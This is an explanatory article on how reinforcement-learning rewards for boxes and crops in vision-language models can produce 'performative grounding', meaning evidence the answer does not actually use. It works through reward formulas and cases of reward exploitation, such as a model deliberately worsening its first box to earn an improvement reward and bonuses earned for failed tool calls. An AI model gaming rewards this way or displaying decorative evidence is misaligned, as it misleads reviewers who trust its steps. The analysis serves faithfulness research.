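# Rewarding intermediate perception steps and the risk of performative grounding

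## Perception steps, rewards and what it means for an answer to depend on a step

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and a written question and writes an answer. Suppose someone gives one a photograph of a busy harbour, 2,246 pixels wide and 1,582 high, and asks what colour the bucket next to the ice-cream stall is. The bucket is about 60 pixels across. The model first writes the coordinates of a box around the bucket, then the sentence "The bucket beside the stall is red", then its answer, "red". Both the box and the answer are correct, but that isn't enough to conclude that the model located the bucket, checked its colour and reported it. We would also need to know that the answer would have been different, or at least less certain, if the box had landed somewhere else.

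A perception step is an intermediate output that indicates where the evidence is, such as a box, a point, an enlarged crop or a description of a region. Developers increasingly train vision-language models to produce these steps before they answer, and some training schemes reward the steps directly. The written reasoning before the answer is called the rationale, or chain of thought. A model rewarded for perception steps may come to rely on them, or it may learn to produce them without using them. "Performative grounding" means displaying visual evidence that the answer does not use. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that zoom into images, calls the same problem unfaithfulness. Neither term implies that the model intends to mislead anyone.

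### From image to answer

*Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes a three-part design that most current models share. A vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of patches, for instance 14 by 14 pixels each, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector converts those lists into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many models write a box as ordinary text, using four numbers, such as 142, 67, 298, 134, to give two opposite corners.

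Small objects are a known weakness of this design. Wu and Xie (2023), in *V*, built V* Bench, a test that uses 191 photographs with the same average size as the harbour photograph. The questions ask for the colour or material of an object, or for the relative position of two objects. Encoders at the time often took images of only 224 or 336 pixels square, so software shrank each photograph first. When the harbour photograph is shrunk to 336 pixels across, the bucket in it is 9 pixels wide, less than one patch. People scored 99% on the test, and GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, scored 55%. Random guessing would score 36%.

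Crop-and-zoom restores detail that was lost when the original photograph was shrunk. The model names a region, and a tool returns an enlarged crop of that region from the original. A box written as text adds only four numbers to the model's text and no pixels.

In either case the full picture normally stays available. Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, write the probability of an answer *a* in a form equivalent to

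$$P(a \mid I, q, s_1, \dots, s_T)$$

where *I* is the image, *q* the question and *s*₁ to *s*ₜ the steps. The steps appear among the conditions, but so do the image and the question, and nothing in the formula sets a minimum for how much the steps must count. If the encoder handles large images, as many recent ones do, the model may get the bucket's colour straight from the full photograph. Or red may just be the commonest colour for buckets in its training data.

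### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

Developers teach a model to write boxes in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to reproduce finished examples. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates its own attempts, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. In *Visual-RFT*, Liu, Sun and colleagues describe the difference as imitation versus trial and error, and report that trial and error needs far less data. When they trained models to tell apart similar species and products using around 100 images, reinforcement fine-tuning raised accuracy by 24.3%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 4.3%.

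A rollout is one complete attempt, including all its steps and the final answer. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A process reward scores the intermediate steps.

Much of this work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model produces a group of *G* rollouts, and each rollout *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then computes the rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

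$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule and a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model limit these changes.

If two of four rollouts on the bucket question give the right answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the correct rollouts boxed the bucket and the other boxed a seagull, both still have an advantage of +1. Under an outcome reward, every token in a rollout shares its advantage, so training reinforces the seagull box along with the bucket box. *VeriGate* (2026) raises this objection to outcome-only GRPO in general. It also objects that when all the rollouts in a group earn the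 same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Process rewards are meant to fill these gaps. In *DeepSeekMath*, a separate model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. A perception step is easier to score if somebody has drawn a reference box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap, and it drops quickly as boxes move apart. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels moves sideways by half its width, the overlap with its original position is 5,000 square pixels out of a combined 15,000, an IoU of one third.

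Some IoU rewards score the final answer rather than an intermediate step. In the detection tasks of *Visual-RFT*, for example, the box is itself what the user wants. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit distinguish this case from one in which the box is part of the reasoning toward another answer. The question of whether the answer depends on the box arises only in the second case.

### Accurate, relevant, used

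Three claims about the box around the bucket are easy to confuse. The box is accurate if it matches the position of the object it is supposed to mark. It is relevant if the region inside it contains the information needed to answer the question. The model used the box if the box was part of how the model reached its answer.

An accurate box can leave out information needed to answer the question. In *Look Where It Counts* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 72.4% of questions about the relative position of objects when given a crop cut to the reference box, and 80.3% when given a crop selected by the paper's own method. The paper attributes the gap to the tight crop, which removes the surroundings needed to judge position. The same problem arises with text. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) says that a number must be read with its unit, a chart mark with its axis and a value in a document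 with its field label. Reference boxes do not always include this context. *Visual CoT* (Shao, Zong and colleagues, 2024) made the boxes for the document portion of its large training set by using text-recognition software to find the words that match the answer and boxing those words. An accurate box around "4.50" may therefore omit the label that shows whether it is the price or the tax.

Conversely, a crop that encloses the reference box and has three times its area may be the better evidence, even though its IoU is only one third.

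A model may not use a perception step even when the step is accurate and relevant. In the harbour photograph, the box meets both conditions because it fits the bucket tightly and the region inside it shows red. Suppose the model also receives an enlarged crop of that region. If the crop is replaced with one of the seagull, with the photograph and question unchanged, and the model still answers "red" with the same probability, then the answer came from somewhere else, perhaps from the full picture or from what buckets usually look like. Inspecting the box would not have revealed this.

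A model can also use a crop without needing it. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) describes an earlier audit method, CounterCredit, which tests whether the model needed each zoom call and whether it used the returned pixels. A model may well take the bucket's colour from the crop when it could have read it equally well from the full photograph. The answer then depends on the crop even though the crop adds nothing to accuracy. So a benchmark score that stays flat when crops are switched off does not show whether the model used them when they were available.

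### Faithfulness as dependence

Research on explanations calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. Nobody can read that process directly off a large model, so researchers need a criterion they can test, such as dependence. An answer depends on a step if changing only that step would change the answer or make it less probable. A step is decorative if the answer does not depend on it, whether or not the step is accurate.

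Dependence comes in degrees. If swapping the crop lowers the probability of "red" from 0.95 to 0.30, the answer depends on the crop much more than if the probability falls only to 0.90. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for a graded notion of faithfulness because every explanation simplifies, so a strict pass-or-fail test would eventually fail them all. Dependence can also be indirect, since the crop may shape a sentence in the rationale that then determines the answer. This complicates the design of interventions, the experiments that change one step to see how the answer responds. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different verdicts, and it regards their validation as an open problem.

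Liu and colleagues require more than dependence. The visual steps must be causally relevant to the answer, and they must also contain enough information to derive the correct answer without help from the text. The first requirement concerns use, and the second is a demanding form of relevance. A model can meet the first without the second, for example by relying heavily on a crop that shows the wrong thing.

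Consistency is a weaker property. A response is consistent if the rationale's conclusion agrees with the final answer, for example if the conclusion is that the bucket is red and the answer is "red". If the conclusion is instead that the bucket is green, that is good evidence that the answer "red" did not follow from the rationale. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer did follow from the rationale, because the same guess could have produced both.

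Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. They point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. They also object to scoring explanations against human-provided labels, because such labels reflect what the model should have done. By that standard, a high IoU with a human-drawn box is a good measure of accuracy but no evidence of faithfulness. Favourable reviews by human raters are no evidence of faithfulness either. Sarch and colleagues trained a model to tie each reasoning step to a point in the image, and raters found its references spatially accurate and helpful for understanding the reasoning. Those qualities make an explanation better, but they do not show whether the answers depended on the points.

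The difference matters most to someone who checks the box instead of the answer. A reviewer with a thousand such photographs to get through might accept any answer whose box looks right, because glancing at a box is faster than finding each small object by eye. This is reasonable if the answers depend on the boxes, since a misplaced box is then a sign of an unreliable answer, and a good one shows at least that the model used the right part of the picture. But if the answers don't depend on the boxes, a good box shows only that the model can locate buckets.

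The reviewer might still do better than chance with decorative boxes, because clear, uncluttered photographs tend to produce both good boxes and good answers. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extreme case, an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Such a correlation is useful until it fails, which with the harbour photographs would happen on unusual cases, such as a green bucket that the model boxes perfectly but calls red because that is its usual answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example with higher stakes, in which a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model arrived at it. They suggest that this may be the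 worst case.

### From supervised boxes to models that crop

The earlier systems learned their perception steps from examples. Wu and Xie's 2023 system listed the objects it lacked detail on, searched for them by dividing the photograph into ever smaller pieces, and placed the resulting crops alongside the original image. It scored 75% on V* Bench, 20 points above GPT-4V. A few months later, Shao and colleagues published 438,000 question-and-answer pairs, each with a box around the key region. About 98,000 of the pairs also included written reasoning. The key regions took up 13.2% of the image on average. Their model predicts a box, receives the matching crop and the full image, and then answers. During training, however, the crop came from the reference box rather than the model's prediction, so the model learned to answer from crops that were always in the right place.

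Reinforcement learning for reasoning began to spread rapidly in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and proper format and placing no constraints on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. One researcher told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models might have drawn on *DeepSeek-R1* in some way. Models that crop images while they reason followed within months. In April, OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, which crop, zoom and rotate images during a chain of thought. OpenAI reported 95.7% on V* Bench and listed redundant tool calls among the limitations. *DeepEyes* (2025) then showed that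 a model could learn to crop through reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning to imitate. By June, a survey by Su, Xia and colleagues, *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), listed fifteen reinforcement-trained systems for exploring images, all built on the Qwen family of open models. It was less clear what the training had taught these models. In early 2026, *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tried to separate the gains due to the zoom tool from those the model would have made without it.

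## What the intermediate rewards pay for

Rewards for perception steps differ mainly in how much of the step they check. The simplest check only that the step is present. Others compare a box with a reference box, compare the rationale with a description of the scene, or have a second model look for errors in the first model's statements about the image. Developers then have to combine the perception reward with the reward for the answer, and how they do this changes what the model learns.

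### Rewards for taking a step at all

A format reward is the most basic kind. A short program checks that the required parts of the rollout appear between the required markers. *SIFThinker* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a response 1.0 if its reasoning alternates between marked regions and marked text and then ends in a marked answer. The program doesn't use the image, so the reward needs no annotated data, but a box around a seagull gets the same reward as a box around the bucket.

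A tool-use bonus checks that the model called a tool such as crop-and-zoom. The reward in *DeepEyes* for a rollout *τ* is

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{acc}}(\tau) + R_{\text{format}}(\tau) + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}}(\tau) > 0]\, R_{\text{tool}}(\tau)$$

The first term scores the answer, the second penalises badly structured output, and the third is a bonus for zooming at least once. The symbol 𝟙[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the model earns the bonus only when its answer is right. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses this reward as a baseline, points out that the reward gives no guidance on which tools to call or how to combine them. The bonus is also the same wherever the model zooms.

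Developers add such bonuses because models otherwise tend to give up zooming. *DeepEyes* reports that a version trained without the bonus soon stopped zooming altogether. It scored 87.4% on V* Bench but only 53.4% on the 4K version of HR-Bench, another test with very large photographs, down from 68.8% before training. A bonus for zooming regardless of the answer gave 87.4% and 72.1%, but zooming stayed at a low level. The conditional bonus gave 90.1% and 75.1%, and the model zoomed more as training went on.

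The bonus requires only questions with known answers, but *DeepEyes* used reference boxes to choose its training questions. For the visual search part of the data, it kept only questions that could be solved by zooming in on the reference region. It also dropped questions the starting model always or never got right. This kind of selection seems to have mattered at least as much as the condition on the bonus. With visual search data alone, selection raised accuracy on V* Bench from 86.9% to 91.6%.

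In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why models give up zooming so easily. They gave an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, instructions for cropping images and selecting video frames, but didn't train it to use them. It answered 23.2% of questions correctly when it used these operations and 49.5% when it reasoned in text alone. An outcome reward therefore steers the model away from the operations before it has learned to use them well. Even after supervised training on 7,500 worked examples, the share of rollouts with a visual operation fell from about 55% to zero within 240 updates of reinforcement learning.

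Their remedy is a "curiosity" bonus, which is largest when few rollouts use an operation:

$$r' = r + \alpha \max(H - \rho,\, 0)\cdot \mathbb{1}[n > 0] + \beta \min(N - n,\, 0)$$

Here *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of visual operations in the rollout, and *ρ* is the share of rollouts for the same question that use at least one visual operation. The settings were *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.05, *H* = 0.3 and *N* = 1, with eight rollouts per question. If one rollout in eight zooms, *ρ* is 0.125 and its bonus is 0.5 × 0.175, or 0.0875. If two zoom, each gets 0.025. If three do, *ρ* exceeds 0.3 and none gets a bonus. Each operation after the first lowers the rollout's reward by 0.05.

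Unlike the bonus in *DeepEyes*, this one is also available to rollouts with wrong answers. Su and colleagues argue that the model will not come to rely on it at the expense of correctness, because it shrinks as zooming becomes common. The bonus does shrink before GRPO normalises the rewards, but normalisation can turn even a tiny bonus into a large advantage. If all eight answers are right and only one rollout zoomed, once, the rewards are 1.0875 for that rollout and 1 for each of the others, which gives advantages of about +2.65 and −0.38. A bonus ten times as large would give the same advantages.

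The curiosity bonus also requires no boxes. It depends only on whether the model attempted an operation, so even a failed attempt can earn it. In one ablation run, the model made calls that returned error messages, answered from text, and received both the bonus and the reward for a correct answer.

If no reward checks where a box falls, the reward for the answer alone determines which boxes training reinforces. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-R1*, looked at what happens in this situation. Their model proposes four boxes per question and writes two answers for each box, using the crop and the full image. The basic reward covers only format and the correctness of the answer. Under ordinary GRPO, rollouts with large regions consistently earned more than rollouts with small ones. Small regions therefore kept getting negative advantages, and the trained model tended to favour prominent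 objects over small but decisive ones. One plausible reason is that a large crop is more likely to include the evidence by luck. (The paper's printed thresholds define "large" as under 10% of the image and "small" as over 30%. This looks like a slip, since the argument only works the other way round.)

Cao and colleagues correct for this by sorting the regions into three size classes and computing advantages partly within each class:

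$$A = \frac{r - \mu_s}{\sigma_s} + \frac{c - \mathrm{mean}(c)}{\mathrm{std}(c)}$$

The first fraction compares a rollout's basic reward *r* only with the rewards of rollouts whose boxes are in the same size class *s*, using that class's mean *μ*ₛ and standard deviation *σ*ₛ, so a small box around the bucket is no longer compared with a box around half the harbour. The second fraction compares all the rollouts for the question, with *c* set to 1 for those in the size class with the highest average reward and 0 for the rest. This still favours whichever size has done best, so the correction is only partial. It raised accuracy on the 8K version of HR-Bench by 1.8 points over GRPO, and the boxes overlapped better with reference boxes. The reward still does not check what a box encloses.

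### Rewards for the right location

A reference box makes such a check possible, at the cost of having someone draw it. *SIFThinker* trains a model to write a series of boxes with comments in between, ideally closing in on the relevant object. The model gets no crops back, so these boxes are only text. The reward for them is

$$r_{\text{bbox}} = s_{\text{end}} + (s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{init}})$$

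where *s*_end measures how well the last box overlaps with the reference and *s*_init does the same for the first box that does not simply cover the whole image.

The overlap measure is a variant of IoU for questions that involve several objects. It averages two scores. The first is the IoU between the combined area of all the predicted boxes and the combined area of all the reference boxes. The second pairs each predicted box with at most one reference box, choosing the pairs with the highest total IoU, and averages the IoU over those pairs. Using both scores makes the reward harder to inflate. A model that scatters boxes across the picture may get some good pairs, but the combined area will be much too large. If it instead draws a single box around three neighbouring buckets, the area may be about right, but the box can match only one of them.

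The term in brackets is meant to encourage the model to correct itself. But the whole formula equals 2*s*_end − *s*_init, so for a given final box, a worse first box means a higher reward. If the final box has an overlap of 0.8 with the bucket, the reward is 0.8 when the first box was just as good, but 1.6 when the first box was on the seagull and missed the bucket entirely. Training can therefore favour rollouts that start with a bad guess and repair it over rollouts that find the bucket straight away. Checking whether this happened would require comparing the first boxes before and after training.

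Chen and colleagues built a training set of nearly 50,000 examples from existing datasets with reference boxes. They used all of it for supervised fine-tuning, but only 200 examples for reinforcement learning. The reward checks that the last box is close to the annotated one, but not that the comment after the box describes what is inside it, or that the answer follows from either. Another term rewards the model for stating how far away each region is, provided every stated value is within 10% of the value in a depth map supplied with the image. That check uses the box the model wrote, not the reference box, so a correct depth for the seagull passes.

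Rewarding the boxes improved the answers. Average accuracy on five datasets was 0.760 with all the rewards, 0.695 without the box reward, 0.663 without the answer reward and 0.753 without the depth reward. These figures don't show whether the model consulted its boxes when answering. Practice at drawing boxes may have made it better at finding objects in general, which would help even if it then ignored the boxes.

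### Rewards for citing a region and repeating a description

Other rewards depend on the rationale's wording. *RegionReasoner* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses dialogues in which later questions refer to regions found earlier, for example "the person behind R1 on the left". In each turn the model describes the whole scene and the region referred to, then writes a rationale, and finally gives the requested location. Two rewards apply to the rationale.

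The citation reward requires the rationale to mention the coordinates of the region in question. If *S* is the set of boxes cited in the rationale and *B* the set of boxes the question refers to, the reward is

$$R_{\text{ref}} = k + \frac{|S \cap B|}{\max(|S|, 1)}$$

where *k* is 1 if the rationale contains any wording to do with boxes, and 0 otherwise. If the rationale cites a box that isn't in *B*, the program halves the total. A turn that refers to no earlier region automatically earns 1.

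A rationale that cites only the one required box scores 2. Adding an invented box lowers the score to (1 + 0.5) × 0.5, or 0.75. A rationale that mentions "the box" without giving coordinates scores 1, more than one that cites both the required box and an invented one. The fraction's denominator is the number of boxes cited, not the number required, so a rationale that cites only one of two required boxes still scores the full 2.

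The prompt already contains the coordinates, so the model can earn this reward by copying them. The program checks only that certain numbers appear in the rationale, and it would give the same score to a rationale that copied the coordinates and then ignored that part of the image. This check therefore doesn't establish the "causal chain from evidence to conclusion" that Sun and colleagues write that the design yields.

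The consistency reward compares the rationale with the model's own descriptions:

$$R_{\text{cons}} = 1.0\,\mathrm{Ov}(s, h) + 0.6\,\mathrm{Ov}(f, h) + 0.4\,\ell(h)$$

Here *s* is the description of the scene, *f* the description of the region and *h* the rationale. Ov is the share of a description's keywords that also occur in the rationale. A program extracts the keywords, mainly nouns for objects. The term *ℓ* is a score between 0 and 1 for using words such as "left", "inside" or "next to". The middle term applies only when the question refers to an earlier region.

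This reward needs no reference descriptions. It can catch a rationale that departs from what the model has just described, but it doesn't compare the descriptions with the image. If the model describes the ice-cream stall as a lighthouse and the rationale repeats "lighthouse", the overlap goes up. The citation reward does need data about regions. For training, Sun and colleagues took the reference boxes from public datasets in which people had described individual objects.

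### A learned judge of visual statements

Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained a second vision-language model, Perceval, to check descriptions against the image. It receives the image, the question and a response, checks each of the response's claims about the image, and lists the exact phrases it classifies as false.

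The judge's training data came mostly from visual search questions. Qwen2.5-VL answered them, with mistakes typical of such models, and a stronger model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, marked the errors. Min and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge, Perceval, to reproduce those annotations. No human has to label each step, but Perceval can learn Gemini's mistakes, and either model may misperceive a bucket 60 pixels wide.

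GRPO normally gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Min and colleagues lower it for the tokens in the phrases that the judge has flagged:

$$A'_{i,t} = A_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\, |A_i|$$

The mask *m* is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and a rollout says that the bucket is red and a dog is asleep beside it, but there is no dog. If the answer is right and the advantage is +1, the phrase about the dog gets +0.5 and the rest of the rollout keeps +1. If the answer is wrong and the advantage is −1, the phrase gets −1.5.

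A false statement in a successful rollout can therefore never receive a negative advantage; even at the strongest setting, *α* = 1, it receives zero. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every *A* is zero and the judge's findings have no effect on that question. The method is best seen as a way to spread the answer reward more sensibly over the tokens, not as a separate reward for accurate perception.

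Training with the judge raised the accuracy of the smaller of Min and colleagues' two models, which has 3 billion parameters, by about 4% over ordinary GRPO on visual search and about 3% on mathematics and charts, although they used the judge only on perception questions during training. Of all the checks described here, this one comes closest to verifying the model's descriptions of images. But a description can be true and still irrelevant to the question. A rollout can correctly describe the sky as blue and then guess the bucket's colour, and the judge would have nothing to flag. A model can also avoid being flagged by describing less.

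### Joining the step reward to the answer reward

Perceval's judgments rescale the advantage already computed from the answer. When the step reward is a number, such as IoU, developers usually either add it to the answer reward or count it only if the answer is right. The second method is called gating, and *DeepEyes* uses it for its zoom bonus.

To see the difference, suppose that a right answer to the bucket question is worth 1 and that the box's IoU counts with a weight of 0.5. The model produces four rollouts, covering each combination of right or wrong answer and good or bad box. Applying the GRPO formula gives these advantages:

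| Answer | IoU | Added reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.8 | 1.4 | +1.25 | 1.4 | +1.22 |
| right | 0.2 | 1.1 | +0.67 | 1.1 | +0.75 |
| wrong | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.99 |
| wrong | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.25 | 0 | −0.99 |

The added rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.52. The gated rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.63.

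When the rewards are added, a good box improves the advantage by the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model learns both to answer correctly and to draw accurate boxes. This makes some sense, because a rollout that found the bucket but misread its colour got part of the task right, and there is reason to discourage it less than one that found nothing. But the model can also make up for poor answers with good steps. In *RegionReasoner*, which adds its rewards, the citation and consistency terms can each contribute up to 2, while all the other terms combined, including those for the final location, can contribute up to 2. A rollout that scores 2 on both citation and consistency but only 0.5 on the other terms gets 4.5, which is more than the 4 given to a rollout that scores 1 on both citation and consistency and the full 2 on the other terms.

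When the reward is gated, a good box counts only if the answer is right, so the model can no longer gain from pairing good boxes with wrong answers. Both rollouts with wrong answers get an advantage of −0.99, so training discourages the accurate box in the third rollout as strongly as the inaccurate one in the fourth. However, gating provides no training signal on questions the model always gets wrong. If all four answers are wrong, every gated reward is 0 and so is every advantage, whereas added rewards would still give advantages of +1 to the two rollouts with good boxes and −1 to the two with bad ones.

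If all four answers are right, the two arrangements give identical rewards of 1.4, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.1, and the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. On an easy question, the entire training signal therefore comes from the boxes, even under gating. The weight matters only when the answers in a group differ. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.01 would not change these advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the weight cancels out.

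The formulas above depend on the answer, the step, and in some cases a reference box or a judge's verdict, but none has a term for whether the answer used the step. Gating links the two only by requiring the model to get both right in the same rollout. The first rollout in the table therefore earns 1.4 whether the model read the colour from the region in the box, read it from the full photograph, or guessed that buckets are usually red. Comparing it with the second rollout does not show whether the box mattered, because two sampled rollouts can differ in their wording and by chance as well as in their boxes. Only an intervention on the box could show that. Some newer rewards include one, or test whether the crop alone is enough to answer the question.

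## How a model can earn the reward without using the step

The model can read the bucket's colour from the full harbour photograph, or it can draw a box, receive the enlarged crop and read the colour there. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) draw these two routes from the photograph to the answer as a causal graph. They add a third, in which the zoom call itself changes the answer whatever the crop shows. For example, a model may become more confident in a guess it had already made because it has just zoomed.

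The program that computes the reward receives only the box and the answer. If it adds a reward for the box, with weight *w*, to the reward for the answer, the expected total is

$$E[R] = E[r_{\text{answer}}] + w\,E[r_{\text{box}}]$$

The first term of the reward depends only on how good the answers are, and the second only on how good the boxes are. If one model drew the boxes and another answered without seeing them, their combined output would earn as much as that of a single model that read every colour from its crop, provided the boxes and answers were equally good. Because the reward is separable, it gives the model no incentive to use the boxes when it answers.

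### When relying on the box costs reward

Relying on the box can even lower the reward. Suppose model P always answers through its box, and it boxes the right object 85% of the time. It answers correctly in 95% of cases when the box is right and 25% when the box is wrong, so its overall accuracy is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.25, or 84.5%. Model Q draws equally good boxes but answers from the full photograph, with 90% accuracy. The box rewards are equal, so Q gets a higher total reward, whatever the weight on the boxes. During training, any change that moves a model from P's way of answering towards Q's will therefore raise its average reward.

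Gating, which counts the box only if the answer is right, narrows Q's lead over P. P gets both right in 80.8% of rollouts, and Q does so in 76.5% if its errors in boxing and answering are unrelated. With a weight of 0.5, P earns 1.249 on average and Q earns 1.283. P would earn more than Q if the weight were above about 1.29. But Q's errors may well be related, because cluttered photographs make both tasks harder. If Q answers correctly every time its box is right, it earns 1.325 at a weight of 0.5 and stays ahead of P at any other weight.

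P wins when the crop is worth enough to make up for the wrong boxes. Let *b* be the share of right boxes, *h* P's accuracy with a right box, *m* its accuracy with a wrong one, and *q* the accuracy of answering from the full photograph. P is more accurate if

$$bh + (1-b)m > q, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad b > \frac{q-m}{h-m}$$

as long as *h* is greater than *m*. In the example, P would need to box the right object about 93% of the time. The table varies the invented numbers, keeping *m* at 25%.

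| Situation | Right boxes | P with a right box | P overall | Q overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket legible in the full photograph | 85% | 95% | 84.5% | 90% |
| Tiny bucket, sharp original | 75% | 95% | 77.5% | 60% |
| Tiny bucket, blurred original | 75% | 60% | 51.3% | 60% |
| Fairly small bucket, early in training | 50% | 95% | 60% | 70% |
| Fairly small bucket, later in training | 85% | 95% | 84.5% | 70% |

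P has the advantage when the object is tiny, because Q can barely see it. P also has the advantage if the vision encoder accepts only small images, provided the tool crops the sharp original. If the original is blurred, enlarging it adds no detail and P loses again. A box written as text, without a crop, can help only by directing the model to the right part of the picture.

A model can also do better than both P and Q by relying on the crop only when the full photograph is unclear, so dependence on the crop should appear mainly on questions about small details. Some evidence supports this. In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary outcome-only training with CounterCredit, which rewards a crop only if it was both needed and used. On V* Bench, CounterCredit's advantage was 15.8 points for the smallest third of the target objects, 3.1 for the middle third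 and 9.4 for the largest, so size isn't the whole explanation.

The last two rows of the table show how a model may fail to become like P even where P would eventually earn more reward. At first the model boxes the wrong object half the time, so it earns more by ignoring its crops. By the time its boxes are good, it may have stopped using them. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that early in training, while a model is still poor at visual reasoning, it can learn to get its answers from the text and then keep doing so.

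### Saturation and shared credit

A crop can't improve an answer that the model would already get right without it. Wang and colleagues test for this by asking for the answer just before a zoom call. They subtract the probability of the most likely wrong option from that of the correct one, and call the model saturated if the difference exceeds 0.95. On V* Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B was saturated before 64% of its zoom calls, DeepEyes before 37%, and Mini-o3, an open model trained for long visual searches, before 21%.

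A model sometimes commits to its final answer in its reasoning before it calls the zoom tool. Wang and colleagues found this in about 58% of rollouts in which the model was saturated before its first zoom or no crop helped, compared with about 28% of rollouts that used the tool effectively.

Saturation also removes the training signal that could have taught the model to use its crops. Suppose the model would answer "red" with a probability of 0.98 before it zooms. Even a perfect crop can add only 0.02. If the crops make no difference, all eight rollouts in a group will be correct about 85% of the time. In those groups, the only training signal comes from a bonus for boxes or zooming, so the model is trained to display evidence for an answer it already has. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed questions that its starting model answered correctly in all eight rollouts. This helps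 at the start, but as the model improves, it will become saturated on some of the remaining questions too.

Even when the answers differ, GRPO can't identify which step in a rollout made the difference, because all the tokens in the rollout share one advantage, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves for outcome rewards. Feng and colleagues point out that this can penalize good steps. If a misleading crop makes the model replace a correct answer with a wrong one, the good reasoning before the crop is penalized too.

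GRPO can still learn which steps are useful. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows that over many rollouts the errors average out and the method recovers the credit due to individual tokens. A step gets credit if rollouts containing it succeed more often. In model P, a box around the right object raises accuracy from 25% to 95%. With large groups and an outcome reward alone, the average advantage is therefore about +0.29 for a box around the right object and −1.64 for a box around the wrong one. For model Q both averages are zero, because its answers are equally good with either box.

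An outcome reward will therefore tend to improve P's boxes, while Q's will improve only by chance. If a model's boxes become more accurate under such a reward, that is weak evidence that its answers depend on them. A reward for IoU removes this evidence because it improves the boxes of both models.

Mixing the two kinds of credit doesn't solve the problem. *SCOUT* (2026), a training method for spatial reasoning, gives the tokens that describe the scene an advantage based 30% on the quality of that step and 70% on the outcome. The paper's reason is that fully separate rewards might improve the intermediate steps while the model neglects the final answer. But if the model doesn't use the description to answer, just as Q doesn't use its boxes, the credit the description gets from answer accuracy averages out to zero, and the description improves only through its own reward.

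Even when a model uses its crops, the reward signal for good crops may be weak. If good crops raise accuracy from 90% to 92%, they change the result in one rollout out of fifty, and GRPO usually compares only four or eight rollouts at a time.

### Rewards that models exploited

Some rewards, unlike those described so far, give the model a reason to make its steps worse. In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to locate parts of objects, such as the handle of a mug. The model draws a box, checks it and then draws a final box, and one of its rewards is for improvement between the two boxes. In a test run, this reward was the final IoU minus the first IoU, or zero if the box got worse. The IoU of the first box rose for a while and then collapsed towards zero.

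Suppose the final box has an IoU of 0.8, and the first box, the final box and the improvement all count equally. If the first box has an IoU of 0.6, the total is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.6. If the first box misses the handle completely, the total is 0 + 0.8 + 0.8, which is also 1.6, so a bad first box doesn't lower the reward. If the first box earns no reward of its own, a worse first box raises the total. The box reward in SIFThinker, which also rewards improvement over the first box, has this second problem.

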